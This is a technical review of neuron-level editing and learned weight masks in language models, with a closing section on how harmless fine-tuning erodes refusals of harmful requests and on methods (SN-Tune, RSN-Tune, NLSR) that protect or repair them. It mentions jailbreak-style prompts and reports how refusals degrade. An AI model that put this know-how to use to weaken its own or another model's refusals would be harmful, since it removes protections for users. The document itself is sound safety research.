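A score based on the model's preferred answer does not distinguish helpful neurons from harmful ones. NeuronLLM, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, makes this distinction. It also uses integrated gradients, but it replaces M with the probability of the correct option, applying softmax only to the scores of the four option letters. Neurons that raise this probability get a positive score and are labeled good, while those that lower it get a negative score and are labeled bad. The method therefore needs the correct answers before scoring.

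Restricting the probability to the four options also changes which neurons score highly. A neuron that adds 1 to all four letters scores 1 under the method of Ali and colleagues, but zero under this one, because it raises all four equally. Li and colleagues compared NeuronLLM with QRNCA, an earlier method that uses the probability of the right answer among all the words in the vocabulary. On 300 questions about named entities, strengthening QRNCA's neurons raised the probability of the right option by 139% on average, but also raised that of the wrong options by 106%. Strengthening NeuronLLM's neurons raised the probability of the right option by 184% and lowered that of the wrong options by 21%.

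To discount lucky guesses, NeuronLLM presents each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and adds up each neuron's three scores. If A is correct in only one version, a neuron that simply favours the letter A might score +0.2 there and −0.1 in each of the others, for a total of zero. The scores don't always cancel completely, because three versions can't put the right answer in all four positions.

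Li and colleagues scored neurons on five questions per task. For each question, they listed the 5,000 most helpful and the 5,000 most harmful neurons, and they discarded any that were helpful on one question and harmful on another. From the rest, they kept the 100 most helpful and the 100 most harmful. To improve performance, they set the values of harmful neurons to zero and doubled those of helpful ones, changing 100 neurons in total, or about 0.03% of those in Llama-2-7B.

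### What silencing bad neurons adds

The tests covered named entities, splitting sentences into phrases (chunking), sentiment, and commonsense questions. Each used 100 questions in three orders. Li and colleagues report relative changes, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 300 for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Original | Bad silenced | Good doubled | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
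| Named entities | 180 | 198 | 224 | 226 |
| Chunking | 128 | fewer than 128 | 135 | 138 |
| Sentiment | 169 | 210 | 203 | 210 |
| Commonsense | 169 | 184 | 181 | 184 |

By itself, silencing harmful neurons produced the full gain on sentiment and commonsense questions. It produced about 40% of the gain on named entities and lowered accuracy on chunking. Changing random neurons added at most about four correct answers on any task.

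Across the four tasks, silencing bad neurons alone raised accuracy by an average of 10.8% of its original value in Llama-2-7B, 19.3% in Baichuan 2-7B and 3.7% in Llama-2-13B. The Llama-2-7B average is slightly too high because it counts the loss on chunking as zero. With the best mix, the average gains were 16.7%, 22.8% and 9.2%, respectively.

Li and colleagues take the mix's advantage as evidence that good and bad neurons act together. However, they reported the best of eleven mixes, which included all bad and all good, so the result couldn't be worse than either pure strategy. On Llama-2-7B, it beat the better of the two by at most three correct answers out of 300. They also seem to have chosen the best mix using the test questions, since they describe no separate set for this. Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their setting before testing.

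The gains also can't be read as benchmark scores. Li and colleagues built each test from 50 questions that Llama-2-7B answered correctly in at least two of the three orders and 50 that it did not, which leaves more room for improvement than an ordinary test on which the model already does well.

A bias toward certain answers may also explain part of these results, despite the shuffling. The sentiment dataset has only three labels, so Li and colleagues added a fourth option, "Not Sure", which is never correct. Any neuron that makes "Not Sure" more likely will count as bad on every question, and silencing it will raise accuracy without making the model better at judging sentiment. Silencing bad neurons also helped most on the sentiment task.

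Some neurons appeared in the lists for more than one task. Changing 100 of these shared neurons improved performance on all four tasks in Llama-2-7B and produced about two-thirds of the total gain. Li and colleagues attribute this to abilities that the tasks share. The tasks all require the model to answer with a letter from A to D, so some of the shared neurons may affect how the model picks a letter. Zhou and colleagues found something similar for label bias, where removing one shared set of biased attention heads raised average accuracy on six tasks from 70.8% to 74.0%.

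### Effects on other tasks

A neuron that lowers accuracy on one task may be essential to another. Ali and colleagues chose a new mask for each task and did not report how any pruned model performed on the other tasks. Li and colleagues did test pruned versions of Llama-2-7B on other tasks. They excluded the common neurons and used larger sets of 500 to 1,200. Each cell gives the change in the number of correct answers out of 300.

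| Neurons chosen for | Sentiment | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | +18 | −20 |
| Commonsense | −31 | +18 |

In both cases the other task lost more than the chosen task gained. These interventions doubled some neurons as well as silencing others, so not all of the losses come from removal. But the results show that a neuron is "bad" only in relation to a particular task. Permanently deleting such neurons could therefore lower accuracy on other tasks, which is the kind of harm the method is meant to fix.

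*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that an extremely small set of neurons is strongly active across many kinds of task, and that removing it makes the model's behaviour collapse. Ali and colleagues select neurons for their influence on the answer, not their activity, but some of the neurons they select could also be highly active. Their search would reject a mask that ruined the model's answers to the ten multiple-choice questions, but not one that only damaged abilities those questions don't use.

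Writing longer text is one such ability. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) took models specialised in maths and code and deleted the neurons that contributed least to the task. Once they had removed more than 15% to 20% of the neurons, accuracy fell sharply and the models failed much more often to produce usable text. Ali and colleagues deleted far fewer neurons, since 40% of one layer is about 1.25% of all the neurons in Llama-2-7B. However, they deleted the most influential ones and tested only short answers.

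A developer can avoid losses on other tasks by keeping the original weights and applying each mask only to its own task. This requires knowing which task each question belongs to, as switching between LoRAs does. With more labelled data, a developer could also train the mask instead of ranking neurons and searching over layers.

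## Learning which weights to remove after fine-tuning

Gradient descent, which trains a model's weights, can also train a mask that marks which weights to remove. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained such masks on models they had already fully fine-tuned. On Llama 3.1-8B, removing the selected weights raised the score on an instruction-following test from 59.6% to 65.6%. The other gains were at most 3 points, and the researchers seem to have used the test benchmarks to choose which layers to mask. Scores on subjects other than the one trained on mostly fell a little.

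### Masks in place of fine-tuning

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) had earlier used learned masks instead of fine-tuning, in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They froze the weights of three small models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. For each of eleven tasks, including sentiment classification, part-of-speech tagging and reading comprehension, they trained a mask that set some of the weights to zero. The mask initially zeroed a random 5% of the weights in the masked layers, and training then changed which ones it zeroed.

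Masking came within 0.7 points of ordinary fine-tuning on all eleven tasks with BERT, and within 2 points with DistilBERT. With RoBERTa it was worse on every task, by up to 1.8 points on ten of them and by 9 points on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples. A mask needs one bit per weight instead of 32, so it takes about 3% of the memory of a fine-tuned copy.

These results suggest that the pre-trained weights already contain most of what the tasks need. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Regularized Mask Tuning* that pre-training leaves knowledge concealed in models that handle both images and text, and that a mask can bring it out. Zhao and colleagues also found that starting with 95% of the weights at zero led to poor results, which they attribute to the loss of pre-trained knowledge.

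But a mask can also create an ability. Zhao and colleagues put a classifier layer with random weights on top of each model and trained that layer only by masking it. The layer learned to classify sentences, although random weights contain no knowledge of sentiment or grammar. Choosing which of millions of weights to keep is a form of training, so a successful mask does not prove that the model already had the ability.

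### Training a yes-or-no choice

Zhang and colleagues start from a fully fine-tuned model with weights Θ and minimise

loss = −(sum over tokens of log P(token | preceding tokens; Θ ⊙ M))

Here M is a mask with an entry of 0 or 1 for each weight, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry. The weights stay fixed, but each has a trainable score. The mask keeps the K% of weights in a layer with the highest scores, so K = 90 removes 10% of them. Zhao and colleagues instead kept every weight whose score was above a fixed threshold, which lets the number of removed weights vary.

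Gradients are a problem here because a small change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was. The mask and the loss then stay the same, so the true gradient is zero and training would never change any score. The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the real mask of zeros and ones to compute the model's output, but treating each mask entry as equal to its score when computing gradients. For a weight w with mask entry m, this gives

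gradient for the score = w × (gradient of the loss with respect to the product wm)

A positive result means that, to first order, moving the weight towards zero would lower the loss, so training lowers its score. The formula also applies to weights the mask has already removed, so they can return.

An invented example with one update on four weights shows both effects. A unit has four inputs, all equal to 1, and the mask keeps the three weights with the highest scores. The target output is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1.

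| Weight | Value | Score before | Kept before | Gradient | Score after | Kept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | Yes | 2 | 0.25 | No |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | Yes | −1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes | 1 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.35 | No | 0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |

Before the update, the output is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, which is too high by 1, so each gradient is the weight times 1. Weight 1 raises the output the most, so its score falls the most, from 0.45 to 0.25. That score is now the lowest, so weight 1 drops out and weight 4 comes back, even though weight 4's score also fell. The new output is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

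The estimator correctly predicted that the loss would fall, but it overestimated by how much. According to the gradients, removing weight 1 and restoring weight 4 should change the loss by −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which would make the loss negative. The actual change is −0.375, because each weight is removed or restored in a single step, and the slope changes over that distance. Training relies on many small updates to correct such errors.

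The method remains in use for other choices. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) selects a fixed number of attention heads by giving each a score s and computing

mask = hard(s) + s − stopgrad(s)

where hard(s) is 1 for the selected heads and 0 for the rest. The last two terms cancel when the program computes the output, leaving 0 or 1. The program treats stopgrad(s) as a constant when it computes gradients, and hard(s) contributes none, so only the middle term counts.

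### Masking a model after fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on maths, coding, instruction following or a mixture of all three. They took the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and learned a mask on data from one subject. The mask removed 10% of the weights in four consecutive layers. In Llama 3.1-8B that is about 87 million weights, or roughly 1% of the model.

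They compared the learned mask with continued full fine-tuning, a random mask, and a magnitude mask, which selects weights by their absolute size. For Llama 3.1-8B fine-tuned on one subject at a time, the scores in percent were:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 55.9 | 14.6 | 42.1 | 37.8 | 17.6 | 9.0 |
| Best full fine-tuning | 76.8 | 24.2 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
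| Continued fine-tuning | 74.4 | 23.9 | 48.6 | 41.9 | 57.5 | 11.3 |
| Random mask | 74.9 | 22.3 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 58.8 | 11.3 |
| Magnitude mask | 75.1 | 22.7 | 49.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 | 11.5 |
| Learned mask | 77.3 | 24.8 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 65.6 | 13.7 |

HumanEval consists of short Python problems, and HumanEval+ checks solutions to the same problems with more tests. IF-Eval checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum length. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge which of two responses is better.

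Continued fine-tuning lowered every score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. Part of the drop may be due to chance. Scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so the best score is probably slightly inflated by luck, and later checkpoints will tend to score lower even if the model is no worse. On GSM8K, however, the drop is about 32 problems out of 1,320, which is probably too many for chance alone.

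The learned mask combines extra training with the removal of weights, so neither control fully matches it. Continued fine-tuning trains the model further without removing anything, and the random mask removes weights without further training. The learned mask was trained for two more passes through the data to find a combination of weights in the four chosen layers whose removal lowered the loss.

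The magnitude mask is a less stable comparison. Its IF-Eval score with Llama 3.1-8B was 23.7% in an earlier version of the paper and 59.8% in the revised version, while the score for ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed. The revision reduced the learned mask's advantage over this control from about 42 points to 6. In the earlier version, the magnitude mask beat the learned one on HumanEval by 39.6% to 31.7% with the Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on the mixture, but scored 0.9% on GSM8K. Either some of these scores are wrong or this control behaves very erratically.

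### Four problems out of 164

HumanEval has 164 problems. On Llama-2-7B, the learned mask raised the score from 29.3% to 31.7%, which is 52 correct solutions instead of 48. The gain on Llama 3.1-8B is also about four problems. Even if only those four results changed, all four would move in the same direction by chance one time in eight. More likely, the mask broke some solutions and fixed others. If it changed the results on 16 problems, a difference of four could easily arise by chance. HumanEval+ uses the same problems, so its gains are not independent evidence.

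The revised paper gives a spread of about 0.4 points for each HumanEval score, which is less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems. The spread presumably comes from repeat runs, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary with a different set of problems.

On GSM8K, the increase from 76.8% to 77.3% is about seven problems out of 1,320. If a tenth of the results changed, chance alone would produce a difference of about eleven problems. MATH is larger, with 5,003 problems in the paper's list, so the same percentage difference is stronger evidence of a real change. Llama-2-7B's increase there from 6.7% to 7.6% is about 45 problems and looks more reliable than the larger percentage gain on HumanEval.

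The 6-point gain on IF-Eval is more convincing if it was measured on more prompts. The paper's list of datasets gives 100 prompts, while the public benchmark has 541. If the mask changed the result on a fifth of the prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.4 points with 100 prompts and 1.9 points with 541. A 6-point gain could be chance with 100 prompts but would be hard to explain by chance with 541. Earlier single-run scores such as 59.8% can't be a whole number of correct prompts out of 100, so either the list is wrong or the score counts the separate instructions within each prompt.

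The consistency of the results is stronger evidence than any single result. Across two Llama models, two kinds of fine-tuning and six benchmarks, the learned mask beat the best fine-tuned checkpoint in all 24 comparisons. If the mask had no effect, it should have lost about half of them. The benchmarks come in closely related pairs, so there are roughly twelve independent comparisons, but winning all twelve by chance would still be very unlikely. This reasoning assumes that the masks were designed without using the test scores.

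### Layers chosen by benchmark score

That assumption is doubtful. To decide which layers to mask, Zhang and colleagues ran a pilot study with 10% of the training data. They learned a mask for each group of four or eight consecutive layers and compared the resulting benchmark scores with those of the fine-tuned model. Both Llama models have 32 layers, so there were eight groups of four. The paper lists only training and test sets, so the researchers apparently chose the layers using the same benchmarks they later reported.

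| Model | Maths | Coding | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4–7 | 20–23 | 0–3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24–27 | 20–23 | 24–27 |

Choosing a mask this way can produce an apparent gain even when no mask helps. Suppose that eight masks have no real effect, and that the number of problems solved varies between them with a standard deviation of two. On average, the best of the eight would still solve nearly three more problems than the fine-tuned model, which is most of the gain on HumanEval.

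The bias in the published scores is probably smaller than that. The final masks came from new training runs on all the data, so luck specific to a pilot mask would not carry over. But the test problems stayed the same, so a group of layers that happened to suit those 164 problems could keep its advantage. Ali and colleagues avoided this by choosing masks with training questions. Zhang and colleagues could have set aside a few thousand of their training examples to do the same, since they had about 162,000 for coding and 679,000 for maths.

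The choice of layers seems to matter a lot. Masks covering 16 layers at a time did much worse in the pilot study, and the researchers acknowledge that their first attempt at masking the whole model did not work consistently. A developer applying the method to a new model would therefore need to repeat the search for layers, and skipping it could make the gains smaller or eliminate them.

### Harmful weights or another way of training

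Zhang and colleagues describe the removed weights as irrelevant or even harmful to the model's abilities. It is also possible that learning the mask is just another way of training, one that overfits less because it can change the model in fewer ways. A mask can only keep a weight or set it to zero, whereas continued fine-tuning can give it any value.

Several results favour the training explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that masks for the same task, learned from different random starts, could differ substantially and still perform about equally well. If a fixed set of weights were harmful, the masks should all have removed them. They trained these masks on BERT without fine-tuning it first, so the comparison is indirect. A more direct test would be to repeat the final step of Mask Fine-Tuning with several seeds and count how many removed weights the masks share.

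Removing weights altogether also seems unnecessary. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning*, applied masks directly to models that answer questions about images, without fine-tuning them first. As well as masks of zeros and ones, they tried soft masks, which multiply each weight by

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−s/T))

where s is the trainable score and T a constant. The multiplier is always between 0 and 1, so a soft mask can shrink a weight almost to nothing but never has to. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the language model, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, was:

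| Method | GQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 5.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 57.8% |
| Wanda mask, then training | 58.2% |
| SparseGPT mask, then training | 58.0% |
| Learned mask, 0.01% removed | 56.1% |
| Learned mask, 0.05% removed | 59.1% |
| Learned mask, 0.1% removed | 53.0% |
| Learned soft mask | 59.0% |

Wanda and SparseGPT are pruning methods that choose weights without reference to the task, and here they also removed 0.05% of the weights. The learned mask did about a point better than either, which is some evidence that it matters which weights are removed. It was also very sensitive to how many weights it removed, and doubling the share from 0.05% to 0.1% lowered its score by 6 points. That could mean few weights are worth removing, but the soft mask did just as well without a fixed number to remove.

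The follow-up attributes the gain to limited capacity. A soft mask can only shrink each weight or set it to zero, so the models it can reach are a subset of those that full fine-tuning can reach with the same total amount of change. By a standard result in learning theory, the upper limit on the gap between training and test performance is no larger for a subset of models than for the full set. This is an argument that masking reduces overfitting, and it does not require any weight to be harmful.

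The theoretical argument for Mask Fine-Tuning is weaker. It uses a bound of the form

loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((C + ln(1/δ)) / (2(n − 1)))

where C is the length of a description of the model, n the number of training examples, and δ the probability that the bound fails. Zhang and colleagues calculate that masking lowers the right-hand side. Suppose the description simply lists every weight of Llama 3.1-8B at 16 bits each. With the coding data, the square root then comes to about 524 before masking and 522 after, while a language model's loss per token is usually around 1. Both bounds are far too loose to guarantee anything. A random mask of the same size would shorten the description at least as much, yet random masks lowered the scores in the experiments.

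Less overfitting may still not be the whole explanation. Plots of the loss around the Llama-2-7B models show that the masked model has lower loss than both the best checkpoint and the model fine-tuned further, on training data as well as test data. A method that only reduced overfitting would usually fit the training data worse than continued fine-tuning does. The plots show only two of billions of possible directions, but they suggest that masking produced improvements that further fine-tuning did not.

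The learning rate could explain that too. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for continued fine-tuning at a lower rate, which did much less damage in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Their main comparison also has no baseline that trains only the four masked layers. If training those layers at a low rate worked as well as the learned mask, there would be little reason to call the removed weights harmful.

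### Scores outside the trained subject

An earlier version of the paper also tests each model on the subjects it was not fine-tuned for. Each cell gives the scores of the untuned, fine-tuned and masked Llama 3.1-8B models, in that order. The scores come from single runs, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Trained on | GSM8K | HumanEval | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.9 / 77.0 / 77.3 | 42.1 / 35.4 / 36.0 | 17.6 / 31.5 / 31.1 |
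| Coding | 55.9 / 60.7 / 58.6 | 42.1 / 51.2 / 53.7 | 17.6 / 5.3 / 4.9 |
| Instructions | 55.9 / 63.0 / 63.2 | 42.1 / 50.0 / 44.5 | 17.6 / 59.8 / 65.8 |

Fine-tuning caused most of the harm. Training on maths lowered the HumanEval score by 6.7 points, and training on code lowered the IF-Eval score by 12.3. The masks barely changed either result. This is unsurprising, since each mask's training loss covered only the subject the model had just learned and did not reward restoring other abilities.

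Across both Llama models and all the benchmarks from other subjects, masking lowered 16 scores, raised 7 and left one unchanged, for an average loss of 0.7 points. The largest loss was on Llama 3.1-8B, where the mask that improved instruction following cut the HumanEval score from 50.0% to 44.5%. That is a loss of nine problems, more than twice as many as the coding mask gained. A random mask left the score at 50.0%, while continued fine-tuning on instructions lowered it to 45.7%. In this case, the learned mask's side effect was closer to that of continued fine-tuning than to that of removing weights at random.

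The models fine-tuned on all three subjects offer a more direct test of negative transfer. Llama 3.1-8B scored 76.8% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on maths alone and 72.7% after fine-tuning on the mixture, a drop of 4.1 points, although the two runs may also have differed in length. A mask learned on maths data raised the mixed model's score to 73.6%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The mixture was much better for coding, with a HumanEval score of 64.4% compared with 51.0% for coding data alone, and the coding mask raised the mixed model's score to 66.3%. A developer who cared only about maths would do better to fine-tune on maths alone than to train on everything and mask the result.

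## Keeping refusals intact when a model is fine-tuned

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually in a separate stage after pre-training. Fine-tuning can weaken this tendency even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Ordinary datasets pair each request with a helpful answer, so the training loss doesn't reward the model for keeping its refusals. In terms of negative transfer, training on the harmless data is the source task, refusing harmful requests is the target task, and the chat model before fine-tuning is the baseline.

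Developers can protect refusals before or during fine-tuning, or repair them afterwards. The better methods of each kind prevent or reverse much of the loss of refusals and lower task accuracy by about a point or less. But nearly all of the evidence comes from automatic scoring, and one group that checked such scores against human readers found that they overstated the loss.

### What harmless data changes

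Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most runs trained a LoRA on 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on general instructions did the most damage. Alpaca caused such a rise in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, with a median of 22 points. Training on the maths problems in GSM8K caused such a rise in only one model.

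A model that refuses less may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but respond differently than before. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which classify a request from a weighted sum of the model's activations. They fitted the probes before fine-tuning and applied them unchanged afterwards. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in every model. At the last token before the answer begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

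The fine-tuned models therefore still carry the information that a request is harmful, but it apparently has less influence at the point where the answer starts. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a route to refusal on the output side of the network. A probe can't prove that the information has lost influence, because it detects information whether or not the model uses it. The probes also had an easy task, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the separation at the end of the request fell to 84% in the models with weakened refusals.

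### A larger loss in Korean than in English

In November 2026, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham measured the loss in four languages in *Lost in Refusal*. They trained a LoRA for Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. Before and after training, they gave the model 291 harmful requests in each of these languages and in Swahili, which was not in the training data. A guard model labeled each answer safe or unsafe. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds.

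| Language | Answers flagged, untuned | Change | Requests refused, untuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.9% | +0.9 | 71.1% | −5.3 |
| Korean | 5.2% | +12.7 | 59.8% | −10.3 |
| Chinese | 8.6% | +4.4 | 66.3% | −8.1 |
| Swahili | 6.2% | +0.3 | 50.9% | −9.3 |

The number of flagged answers rose from about 15 to 52 in Korean, but the changes in English and Swahili were too small to distinguish from zero. Refusals fell almost as much in Swahili as in Korean, so a lost refusal does not always become a harmful answer, although the guard was least reliable in Swahili.

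The Korean training examples did not cause the rise. When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced them with more English and Chinese ones, flagged Korean answers still rose by 13.2 points, and training on English alone raised them by 8.0. A developer who tests a model only in the languages used for fine-tuning could therefore miss the damage. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports effects that vary with the model, the training language and the test language.

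### General damage as an explanation

The fine-tuned model also got worse at following ordinary instructions, with its average score falling from 6.32 to 5.89 on a scale from 1 to 7. It might therefore have lost its refusals because fine-tuning damaged the model generally.

As a control, Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced the LoRA's changes with random changes of the same size. The rate of flagged Korean answers changed by only 0.3 points, so the size of the update does not explain the rise. But the random changes also left the general score intact, so this test can't distinguish lost refusals from general damage.

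They also applied the trained update at a quarter of its strength. The guard flagged 4.0 points more of the Korean answers, and the general score did not detectably fall. The rise in flagged answers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the guard also flags more of a fine-tuned model's answers to harmless prompts. After they subtracted that change, the remaining rise of 3.2 points could have been due to chance.

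Finally, they trained the model to summarise news. Its summaries improved by 8.2 points on a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, and the share of its Korean answers that were flagged rose by 4.5 points. The model had clearly learned its task, but its general score fell by 0.45. General damage is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the rise in flagged answers, though every full-strength fine-tune caused some.

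### How far automatic scores can be trusted

An automatic score can misjudge many answers and still measure a change correctly if its errors are equally common before and after training. To check this, Nikkumbh and colleagues had people read Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. For one seed of Tiny Aya, the guard measured a rise of 14.1 points in unsafe answers. Three native speakers from outside the team found rises of 6.0, 10.4 and 9.6 points. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, marked 5 answers unsafe before training and 11 after it on 145 prompts, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss of safety is therefore probably real, but only 40% to 75% as large as the guard measured.

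The guard's results on harmless prompts suggest the same thing. After the model was fine-tuned, the guard flagged 5.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to these prompts. If that increase comes only from a change in how the model writes, subtracting it reduces the rise on harmful requests from 12.7 to 7.2 points. This correction is rough because the harmless prompts were designed to resemble dangerous ones and nobody read the answers, so some of the flagged answers may have been unsafe.

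Human readers don't settle every case either. On IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, the share of Korean answers that the guard flagged as unsafe rose from 19.2% to 40.3% after fine-tuning. Two readers also found a rise, but two did not. One of the four marked 83 of 150 answers from the untuned model as unsafe, while the guard flagged 31, so that reader and the guard evidently applied different standards.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the test prompts. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, describe a software library for measuring and repairing lost refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and tested it on two common sets of harmful requests. It refused 79.5% of one set and 22.1% of the other.

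### Finding and training safety neurons

If a small part of the network handles refusals, a developer could strengthen that part and leave the rest alone. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for such a part. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers, where they found most of their safety neurons. For a given question, a neuron's importance is

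‖layer output without the neuron − normal layer output‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of the vector. In a feed-forward layer, this equals the size of the neuron's activation times the length of its value vector. A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on every harmful question in a sample. Suppose the threshold is 1 and there are three questions. A neuron with importances of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 qualifies, but one with 5.0, 3.0 and 0.6 does not.

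These neurons make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Disabling them sharply weakened refusals in three models, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The rule uses only harmful questions, so it would also select neurons that the model needs for reading any sentence. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran the same search on Wikipedia text and called the neurons it found foundation neurons. Some neurons appear in both groups.

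Their first method, SN-Tune, uses an update mask to train only the safety neurons. It makes one pass over 50 harmful questions paired with refusals. The harmful score below is the percentage of harmful prompts that succeed, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of prompt designed to get around refusals.

| Model | Harmful score before | After SN-Tune | MMLU before | After SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
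| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 | 65.2 | 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8 | 4.5 | 58.6 | 59.5 |
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5 | 3.0 | 53.4 | 55.7 |

On plain requests alone, Llama3's harmful score fell from 30 to zero. These are large improvements with no loss on MMLU, but a low harmful score does not guarantee a useful model, since a model that can't answer anything would also score low. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-Base for ten passes instead of one, its harmful score and its general ability score both fell to zero. The main tests don't show how often the tuned models refuse harmless requests, or whether training random neurons on the same 50 refusals would have worked as well.

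*NeST* (2026) also trains only safety neurons, but its training data includes harmless prompts with helpful answers as well as harmful prompts with refusals. The harmless prompts are meant to reduce the risk of excessive refusal.

### How much protection survives later training

The score of 2.0 was measured right after safety training. To test whether such protection lasts, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on GSM8K, using Llama2 and Mistral rather than Llama3. They also tested a second method, RSN-Tune, which trains only the safety neurons that are not foundation neurons. They reasoned that later tasks mostly change the foundation neurons, so refusals stored elsewhere should be more likely to survive.

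| Model | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat, untuned | 0 | 16.8% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 41 | 26.5% |
| SN-Tune, then GSM8K | 38 | 27.2% |
| RSN-Tune, then GSM8K | 26 | 26.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, untuned | 36 | 43.7% |
| Fine-tuned on GSM8K | 79 | 63.4% |
| SN-Tune, then GSM8K | 72 | 61.8% |
| RSN-Tune, then GSM8K | 41 | 63.2% |

SN-Tune gave almost no lasting protection. RSN-Tune kept Mistral's score close to its original level but prevented only about a third of the rise in Llama2's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to a shortage of safety neurons outside the foundation group. The scores are whole numbers, which would fit a test of 100 prompts. If so, chance could explain the 12-point difference between the two methods on Llama2, but not the 31-point difference on Mistral.

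The damage from GSM8K is surprisingly large, because Cao and colleagues found little from the same dataset in most models. The two studies used different models and probably different training settings. Zhao and colleagues also scored at least some of their tests by searching answers for keywords, which can misclassify answers when a model's style of answering has changed.

Neither method freezes the safety neurons during the later training. Freezing them leaves the surrounding weights free to change, and *NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which freezing did not fully protect a model against harmful training data.

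### Repairing refusals after training

Yi and colleagues instead repair the model once training is over. Their method, Neuron-Level Safety Realignment (NLSR), needs no further training of the damaged model. It works on models whose safety training and fine-tuning both used LoRA, and the "neurons" it restores are individual entries in the LoRA matrices. It has four steps:

1. Build a reference model that refuses more strongly than the original.
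2. Find the 20% of LoRA entries in the reference model that contribute most to safe answers.
3. In each layer, compare these entries with those in the fine-tuned model. Layers that differ more are more likely to be chosen for repair.
4. In the chosen layers, copy these entries from the reference model and leave all others as they are.

The reference model comes from extending a change that safety training has already made. If W₀ is the LoRA after basic safety training and Wₐ the LoRA after a further stage that teaches the model to prefer safe answers, the reference is

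W = Wₐ + 0.9 (Wₐ − W₀)

An entry that rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in the further stage becomes 0.29.

In the main tests, 5% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful. When all the examples were harmless, the models lost less safety, and NLSR brought Mistral-7B's harmful score below 10%. In one of the main tests, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B to sort news articles by topic (AGNEWS). They then repaired it twice, once using the damage found in that model and once using the damage found in a model trained on SST-2 film reviews.

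| Repair of the AGNEWS model | Harmful score | AGNEWS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 88.8% |
| Damage located in the AGNEWS model | 19.7% | 87.8% |
| Damage located in the SST-2 model | 19.2% | 87.8% |

The repair worked just as well when the damage was located using another task, and it lowered accuracy by one point. The similar performance is not very surprising, because Step 2 uses only the reference model. Both repairs therefore copy the same values into the same entries and can differ only in which layers they change. The version that Yi and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 omits this test.

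Restoring old weights can fail when the rest of the network has adjusted to the new ones, as happened with the output weights of absent tokens. NLSR mostly avoids this problem, and its effect on safety depends on which weight entries it copies. On SST-2, copying random entries lowered the harmful score from 56.6% to 46.1%, while copying the chosen entries lowered it to 20.4%.

However, much of the benefit comes from the stronger reference model rather than from undoing damage. In a separate test on AGNEWS, the harmful score was 44.4% with an ordinary reference and 29.9% with the strengthened one. The two tests list the same settings, so the 29.9% should match the 19.7% in the table. The partly random choice of layers might explain the ten-point gap, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

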